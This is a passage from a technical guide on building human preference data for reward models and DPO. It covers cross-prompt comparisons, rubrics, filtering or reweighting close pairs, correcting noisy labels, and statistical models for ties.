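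Raters must also be able to find the mistake. A harder prompt can widen the gap in quality but also make it more difficult to spot, so agreement may not improve. The prompts should also resemble what users ask. A reward model trained mainly on difficult programming problems may learn little about what makes a good reply to a request for help with a letter.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

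Raters normally compare two outputs for the same prompt, but the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require this. Sun and colleagues propose comparing an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. Suppose a policy's two answers to a history question have scores of 1 and 1.2, and its two answers to a programming question have scores of 3 and 3.2. When raters compare two answers to the same question, they pick the better one 55% of the time. When they compare a history answer with a programming answer, the scores differ by 1.8 to 2.2, and they pick the better one 86% to 90% of the time.

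Sun and colleagues prove that this works on average under certain conditions. Let $r_{x,y}$ be the score of output *y* for prompt *x*, and let ξ(Δ) be the probability that a rater picks the better output when the gap is Δ. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\xi(|r_{x,y_1}-r_{x,y_2}|)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\xi(|r_{x_1,y_1}-r_{x_2,y_2}|)\right]$$

The left side is the average share of correct labels when both outputs answer the same prompt, and the right side is the share when they answer two prompts drawn at random. The theorem requires the scores for each prompt to follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak. The distribution's center and width can vary from prompt to prompt, but its basic shape must stay the same. The function ξ must be smooth and increasing, and each further increase in the gap must raise ξ by less than the one before. The Bradley-Terry formula meets these conditions on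 ξ.

The theorem's weak point is its use of the same ξ on both sides, which assumes that people can compare a history answer with a computer program as reliably as two history answers with the same gap. This seems doubtful, because a rater has to decide what it means for an essay to be better than a program. Some people may choose the answer to the question they find more interesting.

The extra correct labels may also be irrelevant to the reward model's task. When the policy answers a history question, the reward model has to rank history answers, and learning that programming answers usually score higher doesn't help it do that. Comparisons across prompts help only if the reward model learns from them about features that matter for both prompts, such as accuracy or clarity.

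Sun and colleagues tested comparisons across prompts on six language models, with 40,000 comparisons for each, and found that they produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons. When the same-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked outputs out of ten, the reward models often failed to improve on the original model's outputs, and comparing across prompts helped considerably. It helped much less when the pairs were the best and worst of ten. Randomly chosen pairs differed in quality about as little as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary sampling often produces close pairs.

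But the rater in these experiments was another reward model with random errors added. It scored every answer on one scale and was just as reliable across prompts as within them. People are likely to be less reliable across prompts, and the experiments couldn't reveal that problem. A developer should first try the method on a few hundred pairs with human raters and check whether agreement rises as much as the theory predicts.

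Very wide gaps can also be hard to estimate accurately. In the same paper, the upper limit on the error in an estimated gap includes the factor 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is approximately the probability that a rater prefers the better output. This factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair, about 10 for a gap of 2, and 57 for a gap of 4. Sun and colleagues conclude that raters should compare outputs that are fairly close in score. A gap of about 2 is a sensible target, whether it comes from using different prompts, using different models, or pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several samples.

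### Raters who can see more

A developer can help raters notice existing differences between outputs without changing the pairs, so the pairs represent the policy as well as they did before. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge Chatbot Arena comparisons again and check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison.

| GPT-4 Turbo compared with | The two experts agree | Each expert agrees with the site's voters |
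|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 89.8% | 72.8% and 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.4% | 73.8% and 83.1% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between experts and voters to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. This explanation fits the first row better than the second, where one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts that have no single right answer.

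Nakano and colleagues reduced the knowledge raters needed by requiring the model to quote the web pages it relied on. Raters judged whether each source was trustworthy and marked how well it supported each claim, then compared the two answers on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. They only had to check whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. The instructions ranked the criteria, with unsupported information first and irrelevant information usually last.

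A comparison took about ten minutes, and most of the steps were optional 90% of the time. The 73% agreement rate doesn't by itself show how much the procedure helped. The procedure also defines quality in a way that may favor an answer that quotes an unreliable page convincingly over one that is correct but poorly sourced.

Adding raters to each pair is simpler, but a few extra votes help little when the gap in quality is small. Spending the money on a specialist makes more sense when the pair contains something a specialist could find.

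### Rubrics for strong outputs

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. Zhang and colleagues used rubrics to train on outputs from stronger models without the drawbacks they had found with an ordinary reward model. GPT-4.1 wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt and gave each a weight from 1 to 3. A smaller model then checked which criteria an answer met, and the answer's score was the weighted share of criteria met. Whether an answer mentions the right diagnosis, for example, doesn't depend on the writing style of the model that produced it.

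Rubrics easily produce ties between good answers. In one example, a girl had repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compared the answers and revised the rubric. One new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only the first answer mentioned imaging. Another concerned further nerves that might be affected. Under the revised rubric, the first answer scored 25 out of 27 and the second scored 22.

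Zhang and colleagues repeated this step by scoring a pool of answers with the current rubric, comparing the top two, and adding to the rubric whatever distinguished them. They concentrated on the best answers because, in training against a reward model, a mistake about which outputs are best does much more damage than one about which are worst. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty for drifting from the original policy has a weight of 0.2, the factor for the best output is 148 times the factor for the worst.

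The table shows how often different rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own choice between two answers. The researchers counted equal rubric scores as errors, which is why some figures are below 50%.

| Rubric | Two answers from the weaker model | Two answers from the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 66.2% | 40.3% |
| Revised using one pair of good answers | 67.9% | 42.2% |
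| Revised using one pair of excellent answers | 66.7% | 45.8% |
| Revised using four pairs of excellent answers | 68.9% | 49.2% |
| The same, with answers from many models | 69.8% | 47.9% |

Revising the rubrics helped most with the stronger model's answers, but even the best rubrics were still much less accurate on those than on the weaker model's. The revised rubrics also gave better results in training. On medical questions, the policy's win rate rose from 21.7% with the first rubric to 34.4% with the last, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

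GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the correct answers for the table and judged the win rates, so part of the improvement may reflect its biases. The HealthBench result is better evidence because medical experts wrote those criteria. For their general-purpose prompts, the researchers chose questions with an objectively better answer and left out creative writing. When raters disagree about how long or how warm an answer should be, a rubric only records one side's preference.

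Human raters can use the same method. When two careful raters call a pair of strong answers a tie, the developer can ask them to list the differences and say whether any should matter. For example, a missing instruction to get an urgent scan should matter. The raters' judgments become criteria for later pairs, which can then be sampled directly from the current policy.

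## Whether to drop, keep or reweight close pairs

Many developers drop close pairs before training because the labels are unreliable. This removes noise, but it can also remove most of the information about how to rank two strong outputs. The right choice depends partly on whether the pairs will train a reward model or be used directly for DPO.

### How filters find close pairs

Filters rely on indirect signs that a pair is close, and each sign can mislead.

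| Measure | Pairs the filter drops | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference strength | Slight preferences | Dropping clear pairs that went to cautious or unsure raters |
| Vote split | Pairs on which raters disagree | Dropping pairs that divide people by taste, or that split by chance |
| Difference between reward model scores | Pairs with nearly equal scores | Dropping pairs whose difference the reward model can't detect |
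| Disagreement between several reward models | Pairs that the models score differently | Dropping unusual pairs, whether close or not |

Vote splits are an unreliable measure of how close two outputs are in quality when there are only a few votes. Suppose three raters label each pair and the developer keeps only the unanimous ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this rule drops 31% of the pairs with a quality gap of 2 and keeps 26% of those with a gap of 0.2.

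Filters based on scores need no extra human labels. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to put another model's internal activity into words, scores eight outputs per input, pairs the best with the worst, and keeps the pair only if the scores differ by more than 0.2. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) also sets a minimum difference, then takes the four pairs with the widest gaps for each prompt. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which is about models that read text in images, considers the quality of the two outputs as well as the gap between them, because two poor outputs give the model no reliable example to follow.

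A filter based on a reward model's scores repeats that model's errors. If two history answers differ only in the date of a treaty, a reward model with no information about the date scores them almost equally, and the filter drops the pair that could have corrected the model.

Disagreement between reward models is a poor way to identify pairs that are close in quality. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons in different random orders. The models disagreed most about pairs where they strongly supported or strongly contradicted the rater's label, and least about pairs in between. Dropping the pairs with the most disagreement would therefore remove many of the clearest ones. Wang and colleagues instead measured preference strength by averaging the ten models' score differences.

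### Close pairs and wrong labels

Wang and colleagues took pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of human comparisons. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected output's score from the preferred output's and averaged the result over the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means that the models on average scored the rejected output higher, even though they had been trained on the rater's label.

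In one pair with an average of almost zero, a user asks for help with a running routine. One output asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program they want. In a pair with an average of 9.16, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the rater preferred a refusal to an answer that gave an address.

To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54% of those near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. Most labels in the lowest group are therefore probably wrong, and agreement near zero is close to chance.

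Wang and colleagues then sorted the training data by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than random guessing. Those trained on the next two, where the average strength was around zero, were right about half the time. The other six tenths produced useful models, although the tenth with the strongest preferences did not produce the best one, perhaps because simple features are enough to tell such pairs apart.

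The reward model thus learned almost nothing from close pairs alone, while wrong labels clearly harmed it. This doesn't show that close pairs are useless when combined with clear ones. The researchers also selected close pairs that ten reward models couldn't learn to rank, so another reward model would probably struggle with them too.

Wang and colleagues changed how they trained on pairs instead of dropping them. Reversing the labels in the fifth of the data with the weakest preferences made that data useful. They also tried soft labels, which train the model to be less certain about which output is preferred, and a margin, which requires wider score gaps for stronger preferences. Soft labels helped with the strongest preferences, where ordinary training quickly drove the loss to almost zero by fitting superficial patterns. A margin helped only slightly there but improved results on the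 full dataset.

The researchers compared ordinary training with four alternatives: reversed labels, a margin, both together, and a margin with soft labels for pairs whose average was negative. Ordinary training and the margin alone did best on the original test labels, peaking after about 4,500 steps and then declining. But their accuracy fluctuated on test pairs that GPT-4 had relabeled and on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the human. The methods that corrected labels were steadier and better overall, which suggests the others had partly learned the errors in the original labels.

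Correcting labels also made reinforcement learning more stable. When the researchers switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, policies drifted suddenly if the reward model was trained in the ordinary way or with the margin alone, and steadily if it was trained on corrected labels. In GPT-4 evaluations, all four alternatives did clearly better on harmful requests than ordinary training did, but the improvement on 100 ordinary requests was smaller.

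This approach can mistake a minority taste for an error. If 70% of raters like short answers, a label from one of the other 30% contradicts the general pattern, and reversing it erases a real preference. GPT-4 is only a partial check, because its judgments may also favor the majority's taste.

### What developers gain by dropping close pairs

For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward model and its DPO policy only on pairs that raters had marked "significantly better" or "better". It discarded pairs marked "slightly better" or "marginally better" because the two responses were too similar. This shows that a leading developer found the rule acceptable, but Meta published no comparison of results with and without it.

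In theory, the noise in close pairs shouldn't bias a reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 45% of labels will favor the worse output when the two outputs' scores differ by 0.2, and over many pairs these errors largely cancel out. Dropping close pairs can still help if the reward model memorizes individual labels, if carelessness makes raters err more often than the formula predicts, or if the pairs improve the model too little to justify the extra training.

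Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, offer a mathematical argument that close pairs do harm. A pair usually has one label, which counts as a certain win, whereas the ideal loss would give the preferred output a weight of *p* and the other a weight of 1 − *p*. The squared error from this shortcut is

$$(1-p)^2 \Delta^2$$

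where Δ is the difference between the reward model's scores. Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately and conclude that data with a high and consistent *p* have the smallest error. But *p* and Δ are closely related: under the Bradley-Terry formula, one determines the other. If the scores are correct, the error is 0.057 for a gap of 2 and only 0.008 for a gap of 0.2. The formula therefore gives no reason to drop close pairs.

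Their experiments are better evidence. They trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, sorted the pairs by score difference, and trained new reward models on subsets containing the 40% to 90% of pairs with the widest differences. They then trained policies against these reward models and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the test data. They also tested the method with DPO. The table shows the best result from each kind of subset.

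| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Widest differences | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The filter improved every policy by 5 to 11 percentage points. Part of this gain may be luck, because the table reports the best of several subset sizes. For Mistral, a random 60% of the data also beat the full set by 4.5 points, which gives an idea of how much results vary. But the filter beat random selection at almost every subset size. Keeping less than about half of the pairs generally made the policies worse, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the remaining preferences were too simple.

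The filtered reward models were no more accurate than the others on human test labels, but they had higher "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a reward model gives to the preferred output. If accuracy stays the same, a higher average mainly means the scores are further apart.

The filter may also have worked by removing wrong labels. In the fifth of the data with the smallest score differences, GPT-4 matched the human label less than half the time, which is less than we would expect if the pairs were merely close. A wrong label can pull two scores together during training, so a small difference may indicate a mistake. But the filter uses only the size of the difference, so it keeps a wrong label when the initial reward model scores the rejected output much higher.

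Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, tested the effect of ambiguous labels in a simulation where they knew the true scores. They generated 16,384 training comparisons and replaced 10% to 80% of the labels with random ones that gave each output a 40% to 60% chance of winning. Replacing more labels led to greater *regret*, the average quality lost by choosing the output that the reward model scores highest.

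But the researchers chose which pairs to corrupt without considering the true gap between the outputs. A pair with an obvious winner could get a random label, so the setup resembles careless rating more than disagreement over close pairs. They also didn't test whether dropping the ambiguous labels would have helped.

Luo and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret that depends on how often the best output has a close rival:

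$$\text{regret} \le c\,(\text{squared error of the scores})^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

Here *c* is a constant, and α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when close rivals are rarer. With a squared error of 0.01, and leaving out *c*, the limit is 0.22 when α is 0 and 0.10 when α is 0.5. A reward model's errors therefore do less harm when choices are clear. But a developer can't make choices clearer by dropping close pairs from the training data, because the policy will still produce close outputs when people use it.

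### Mixing clear and close pairs

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training sets of equal size that differed in how much raters agreed. They used summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' data that more than one rater had labeled. Raters split 11 to 11 on one comparison, and all 22 chose the same summary on another.

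The researchers built four sets of 2,000 comparisons: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, pairs covering the full range of agreement, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The full-range set produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate one.

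They also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
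| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model learned most about factual consistency from high-agreement pairs, probably because raters tend to agree about clear factual errors. It learned more about coherence and about which content matters from the full range of pairs, but much less about facts. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this difference.

A developer who drops close pairs from existing data is left with less data. Gooding and Mansoor instead replaced close pairs with clear ones, so every set had the same size. That should have favored the high-agreement set, yet the mixture did better. The exact ranking could change in a larger experiment, since each set had only 2,000 pairs, but the poor result for the low-agreement set fits what Wang and colleagues found.

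### Why close pairs can cause more trouble in DPO

DPO can make the preferred output less likely, a problem called *likelihood displacement*. DPO's loss depends on how much the policy has raised the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. If the log probability of the preferred output falls by 1 and that of the rejected output falls by 3, the loss improves although both outputs have become less likely. This is especially a risk when two outputs share most of their wording, because lowering the probability of one also tends to lower the probability of the other. A separate reward model doesn't have this problem because it produces only scores, and a shift that affects both scores equally makes no difference.

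Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, studied close pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which AI models rated the outputs. They took 5,000 pairs from each of three ranges of rating difference and trained Llama 3 8B separately on each set with DPO. The policies trained on closer pairs performed worse.

Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO for pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, starting with the widest differences. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, it discards the rejected output and trains the policy to imitate the preferred one, as in supervised training. The table compares MixDPO with standard DPO and with SelectiveDPO, which drops difficult pairs. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge picks the policy's answers over those of GPT-4 Turbo, and its adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

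| Method | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

In a more direct test, Pang and colleagues kept the first stage of training the same and varied only how they handled the close pairs. Supervised training on those pairs gave a higher adjusted win rate than dropping them. But on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts, MixDPO's win rate was 16.6%, compared with 20.4% for standard DPO.

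The benefit also depended on moving only the closest pairs to supervised training. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the adjusted win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5, it was 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training.

Supervised training makes a wrong label on a close pair less harmful, since the policy imitates one of two outputs of nearly equal quality. This helps only if both outputs are good. It also discards the comparison, so the policy sees another good answer but doesn't learn why it might be better than a similar one. For Llama 3, Meta combined supervised and preference training by adding a term to the DPO loss that favors a high probability for the preferred output.

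In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five public DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the preferred output had the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The researchers suggest that some labels reflect arbitrary choices between nearly identical outputs. In the fifth, which contains only code, the scores matched the labels more often, perhaps because errors in code are easier to spot.

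Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets and kept only pairs with good prompts in which the preferred output scored higher than the other. They also dropped pairs in which the preferred output scored poorly compared with the rest of its dataset. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best single dataset. A Llama model trained on these pairs had a slightly higher average across 14 tests than one trained on TuluDPO (54.2 against 54.0), but it did worse at coding and following instructions. They then added back 17,000 math and coding pairs, and 3,000 pairs whose prompts were mainly requests for information or reasoning. The average rose to 56.0, and the model now beat the TuluDPO version at both coding and following instructions.

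The audit is better evidence about contradicted labels and lost variety than about close pairs, because the filter checked only which output scored higher, not by how much. A very close pair could pass if its label matched that order.

The case for dropping close pairs is stronger when the labels come from a single AI judge. Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over many pairs, but an AI judge may repeat the same mistake. For example, a slight bias toward long answers can make it prefer the longer answer in every close pair. Most of the evidence from DPO comes from AI labels. Lin and colleagues tested DPO on human labels, but their filter may have removed labeling mistakes along with close pairs.

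### What a filter removes as the policy improves

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that how developers build preference data determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. Dropping close pairs, like comparing only the best and worst of several samples, gives the reward model little training in choosing between two good answers.

A fixed filter also removes more data if later outputs are more alike. If the differences between outputs' scores are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, a rule that drops pairs differing by less than 0.5 removes 20% of them. If the standard deviation later falls to 0.5, the same rule removes 68%. Some prompts may disappear altogether, as in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, which excludes any input that has no acceptable pair.

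Choosing the worse output from a close pair does little harm, so close pairs matter less while the policy still makes large mistakes. They matter more later, when small differences are most of what is left to improve.

Wang and colleagues found that their reward model barely distinguished between outputs for the same prompt once reinforcement learning had changed the policy. Their method, MetaRM, pushes the scores of these new outputs apart before each round of learning from the old labeled pairs. They report improvements over three to four rounds of training. But nobody has labeled the new outputs, so MetaRM spreads their scores without data on which output is better.

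Meta had a related problem with supervised training data for Llama 3. It kept coding answers only if an AI judge gave them full marks for correctness and style. Test results fell at first because the filter removed too many hard prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

A pair can be hard for a reward model without being close in quality. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model partly on pairs in which a weaker model wrote the good output and a stronger model wrote the bad one. The researchers got the bad output by giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt. That output is well written but answers the wrong question, so the label is reliable even though the bad output looks better superficially. They also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work.

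### Relabeling instead of dropping

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, looked for pairs that were difficult for their reward model. They started with pairs that people had checked carefully, found those that the model got wrong or got right with low confidence, and retrieved similar pairs from a large pool for relabeling. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each pair the model got wrong. They retrieved four if the model gave the correct output a probability of 0.55, and one if the probability was 0.88.

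How much relabeling helped depended on the quality of the new labels. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 points across several tests. Relabeling added 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two outputs, 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer required, and 3.2 when they could also check facts and code with outside tools. In a separate comparison, human labels added 2.3 points, while AI labels alone added only 0.1.

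Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of rejected pairs when the evidence favored the other output, and the reward models improved further. But this requires evidence that the original label was wrong. When two outputs are almost equally good, reversing the label only replaces one weakly supported label with another.

### A filtering decision

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs with one human label each. The quality gap is 2 for 1,000 of the pairs, 1 for 3,000 and 0.2 for 6,000, the same mix as in the later batch above. Raters called their preference slight in 20% of the pairs with the widest gap, 40% of the middle group and 80% of the closest pairs. They marked both outputs as good enough to send to a user in 3,600 of the closest pairs and 400 of the middle group.

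The developer considers dropping every slight preference. The table assumes that errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that, at a given gap, slight preferences are wrong as often as clear ones.

| | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a gap of 2 | 800 | 200 |
| Pairs with a gap of 1 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Pairs with a gap of 0.2 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Labels that favor the worse output | 1,120 | 2,510 |
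| Labels that favor the better output | 2,680 | 3,690 |
| Pairs with two good outputs | 960 | 3,040 |

The filter lowers the share of wrong labels from 36% to 29%, but it discards 62% of the data, including more right labels than wrong ones. If quality depends on one feature, as in the earlier example, the remaining pairs carry 66% of the information about how much that feature matters. Most of the lost information was in the 1,200 pairs with a gap of 1 that raters called slight. The 4,800 closest pairs that the filter drops carry about 4%.

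That calculation favors dropping the closest pairs, if the developer could identify them. But it assumes the same feature matters in every pair. Between two good outputs, the important difference may be one that rarely appears in other pairs, such as whether a medical answer mentions an uncommon side effect. The filter removes 76% of the pairs from which the reward model could learn about such differences.

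The developer could keep all pairs and give slight preferences half weight in the loss. Wrong labels would then make up 34% of the total weight, and the 4,000 pairs with two good outputs would count as much as 2,480 full-weight pairs.

A third option is to drop slight preferences except the 3,040 between two good outputs, and have specialists relabel those. If the specialists are five times as sensitive as the original raters, they will choose the better output 73% of the time when the gap is 0.2, and 99% of the time when it is 1. The training set would have 6,840 pairs, including all 4,000 with two good outputs, and 28% of its labels would be wrong. It would be 80% larger than the filtered set, with a slightly lower share of wrong labels. At ten minutes per pair, relabeling would take about 500 hours.

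The developer could first have specialists relabel 300 of these pairs and see how often they overturn the original label. If they rarely do, the original labels are better than the developer feared, and there is little reason to drop the pairs. If specialists often overturn the labels but agree with each other, relabeling the rest is probably worth the cost. If they often overturn the labels and also disagree with each other, half weight is a sensible choice for a reward model. For DPO, the developer should check whether preferred outputs become less probable during training and, if so, try supervised training on the closest pairs.

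## Training a reward model on ties

Raters who have to pick a winner give even a close pair a label that a developer can keep, drop or reweight. A tie has no winner, and the Bradley-Terry formula allows only a win or a loss, so the developer has to decide what the reward model should learn from it. Ties can make up much of the data. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people compare AI-generated videos. A reward model that scored the test pairs at random matched 59% of the motion-quality labels. It could do that by calling every pair a tie, so about 59% of those labels were probably ties.

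### Four ways to use a tie

The simplest choice is to discard ties and train on the rest. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the statisticians Rao and Kupper objected to this in 1967, because a "no preference" answer also contains information. If raters call a tie between a long answer and a short one, that is evidence that length doesn't matter much for this prompt. A reward model trained only on wins misses this evidence and may learn to favor length because longer answers happened to win on other prompts.

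A developer can also pick a winner at random for each tie, but a reward model that memorizes individual labels will then learn differences that no rater saw.

A *soft label* avoids this by giving the pair a target of 0.5 instead of 1 or 0. If *d* is the difference between the two scores, $r_A - r_B$, the loss for a tie is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

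A soft label can record a tie as half a vote for each output, as Christiano and colleagues did. The loss for this label is the average of the losses for the two possible winners, and it is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. The soft label therefore has the same average effect as picking a winner at random, without the noise.

The most complete option is to treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. The reward model can then predict ties as well as learn from them, but the developer needs a formula for how the probability of a tie depends on the gap between the two outputs' scores, and a setting for how readily raters call ties.

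### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Rao and Kupper assumed that people can't perceive very small differences. In their model, a rater sees the true gap plus a random error. The rater picks A if the perceived difference is above a threshold α, picks B if it is below −α, and calls a tie if it is anywhere in between. With the same kind of random error as in the Bradley-Terry model, this gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(d+\alpha) - \sigma(d-\alpha)$$

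Papers usually write the model in terms of θ, which is $e^{\alpha}$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A})}$$

Davidson (1970) started from a different principle: allowing ties shouldn't change the odds between the two outputs. If A is three times as likely to win as B when raters must choose, it should still be three times as likely to win when they can call a tie. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. The result is the model used earlier for Chatbot Arena votes:

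$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}$$

Chen and colleagues write 2ν where these formulas have ν. Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when ties are impossible, that is, when θ = 1 or ν = 0.

To compare the models, suppose that raters call a tie one third of the time when two outputs are equally good. Then θ = 2 and ν = 1. Each cell below gives the probabilities of a win for the better output, a tie, and a win for the worse output.

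| Quality gap | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 / 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.37 / 0.33 / 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.79 / 0.15 / 0.06 | 0.67 / 0.24 / 0.09 |

The models predict almost the same rate of ties for close pairs, but Davidson's predicts more ties when one output is much better. A developer can find out which model fits better by checking how often raters call a tie on pairs with an obvious winner.

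The setting for ties, θ, also matters. In the Rao-Kupper model, if raters call a tie on a share *t* of equally good pairs, then θ = (1 + *t*)/(1 − *t*). Chen and colleagues assumed a share of one half, which gives θ = 3, while several other experiments use θ = 5, which assumes two thirds. If the true θ is 2 and the developer sets it to 5, the reward model will estimate a score gap of 2 as about 2.8, because θ = 5 predicts too many ties at the true gap and a wider gap brings the prediction closer to the data. Estimating θ from the data along with the scores is safer. Raters differ in how readily they call ties, so a project with many labels per rater could also estimate a separate θ for each person.

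### What a tie does to the two scores

Suppose the reward model scores output A above output B, and a rater calls the pair a tie. The table shows how strongly each method pulls the two scores together, measured by the slope of the loss. The last two rows use θ = 2 and ν = 1.

| Method | A leads by 0.2 | A leads by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the tie | 0 | 0 |
| Random winner, on average | 0.05 | 0.38 |
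| Soft label of 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Davidson | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The average for a random winner combines two opposite effects. When A's score is 2 higher than B's, a label for B pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.88, and a label for A pushes them further apart with a strength of 0.12.

After a tie, the Rao-Kupper loss pulls the two scores together most strongly. The model assumes that raters call a tie only when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, and under that assumption a tie is strong evidence against a wide gap. The loss also responds more strongly to some wins. If the two scores are equal and a rater picks A, it pushes them apart with a strength of 0.67, compared with 0.50 under Bradley-Terry or Davidson.

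DPO training normally starts with the policy identical to the reference model, so every score difference is zero and a tie has no effect under a soft label or either tie model. Ties begin to matter only after training on wins has created a score difference between tied outputs. Chen and colleagues explain that ties then keep the policy close to the reference model. When people prefer each output half the time, the ideal DPO policy keeps the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities the same as in the reference model.

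### How much it matters to ignore ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate what happens when raters follow the Rao-Kupper model but have no tie button, and choose at random whenever they would have called a tie. A Bradley-Terry reward model with unlimited data then estimates a true gap Δ as

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

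The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the estimated gap is too small. A soft label shrinks the estimate in the same way, because on average it is equivalent to picking the winner at random. Discarding ties can make the estimated gap too large. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry model would estimate for a true gap of 2.

| How raters behave | Ties discarded | Random winners or soft labels |
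|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 2.52 | 1.83 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 2.00 | 1.31 |

None of these errors changes which output has the higher score. If all gaps shrink by the same proportion, a developer can also compensate by weakening the penalty on the policy's drift. With θ = 2, the shrinkage is nearly uniform, as a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.18 and a gap of 2 becomes 1.83. With θ = 5, a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.11 and a gap of 2 becomes 1.30, so close pairs lose proportionally more. The problem is therefore serious mainly when raters call ties very often.

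The calculation also assumes that raters who would call a tie don't lean toward either output, but the apparent ties in *HelpSteer2-Preference* cast doubt on this. The more often these raters pick the better output when forced to choose, the less the gap shrinks.

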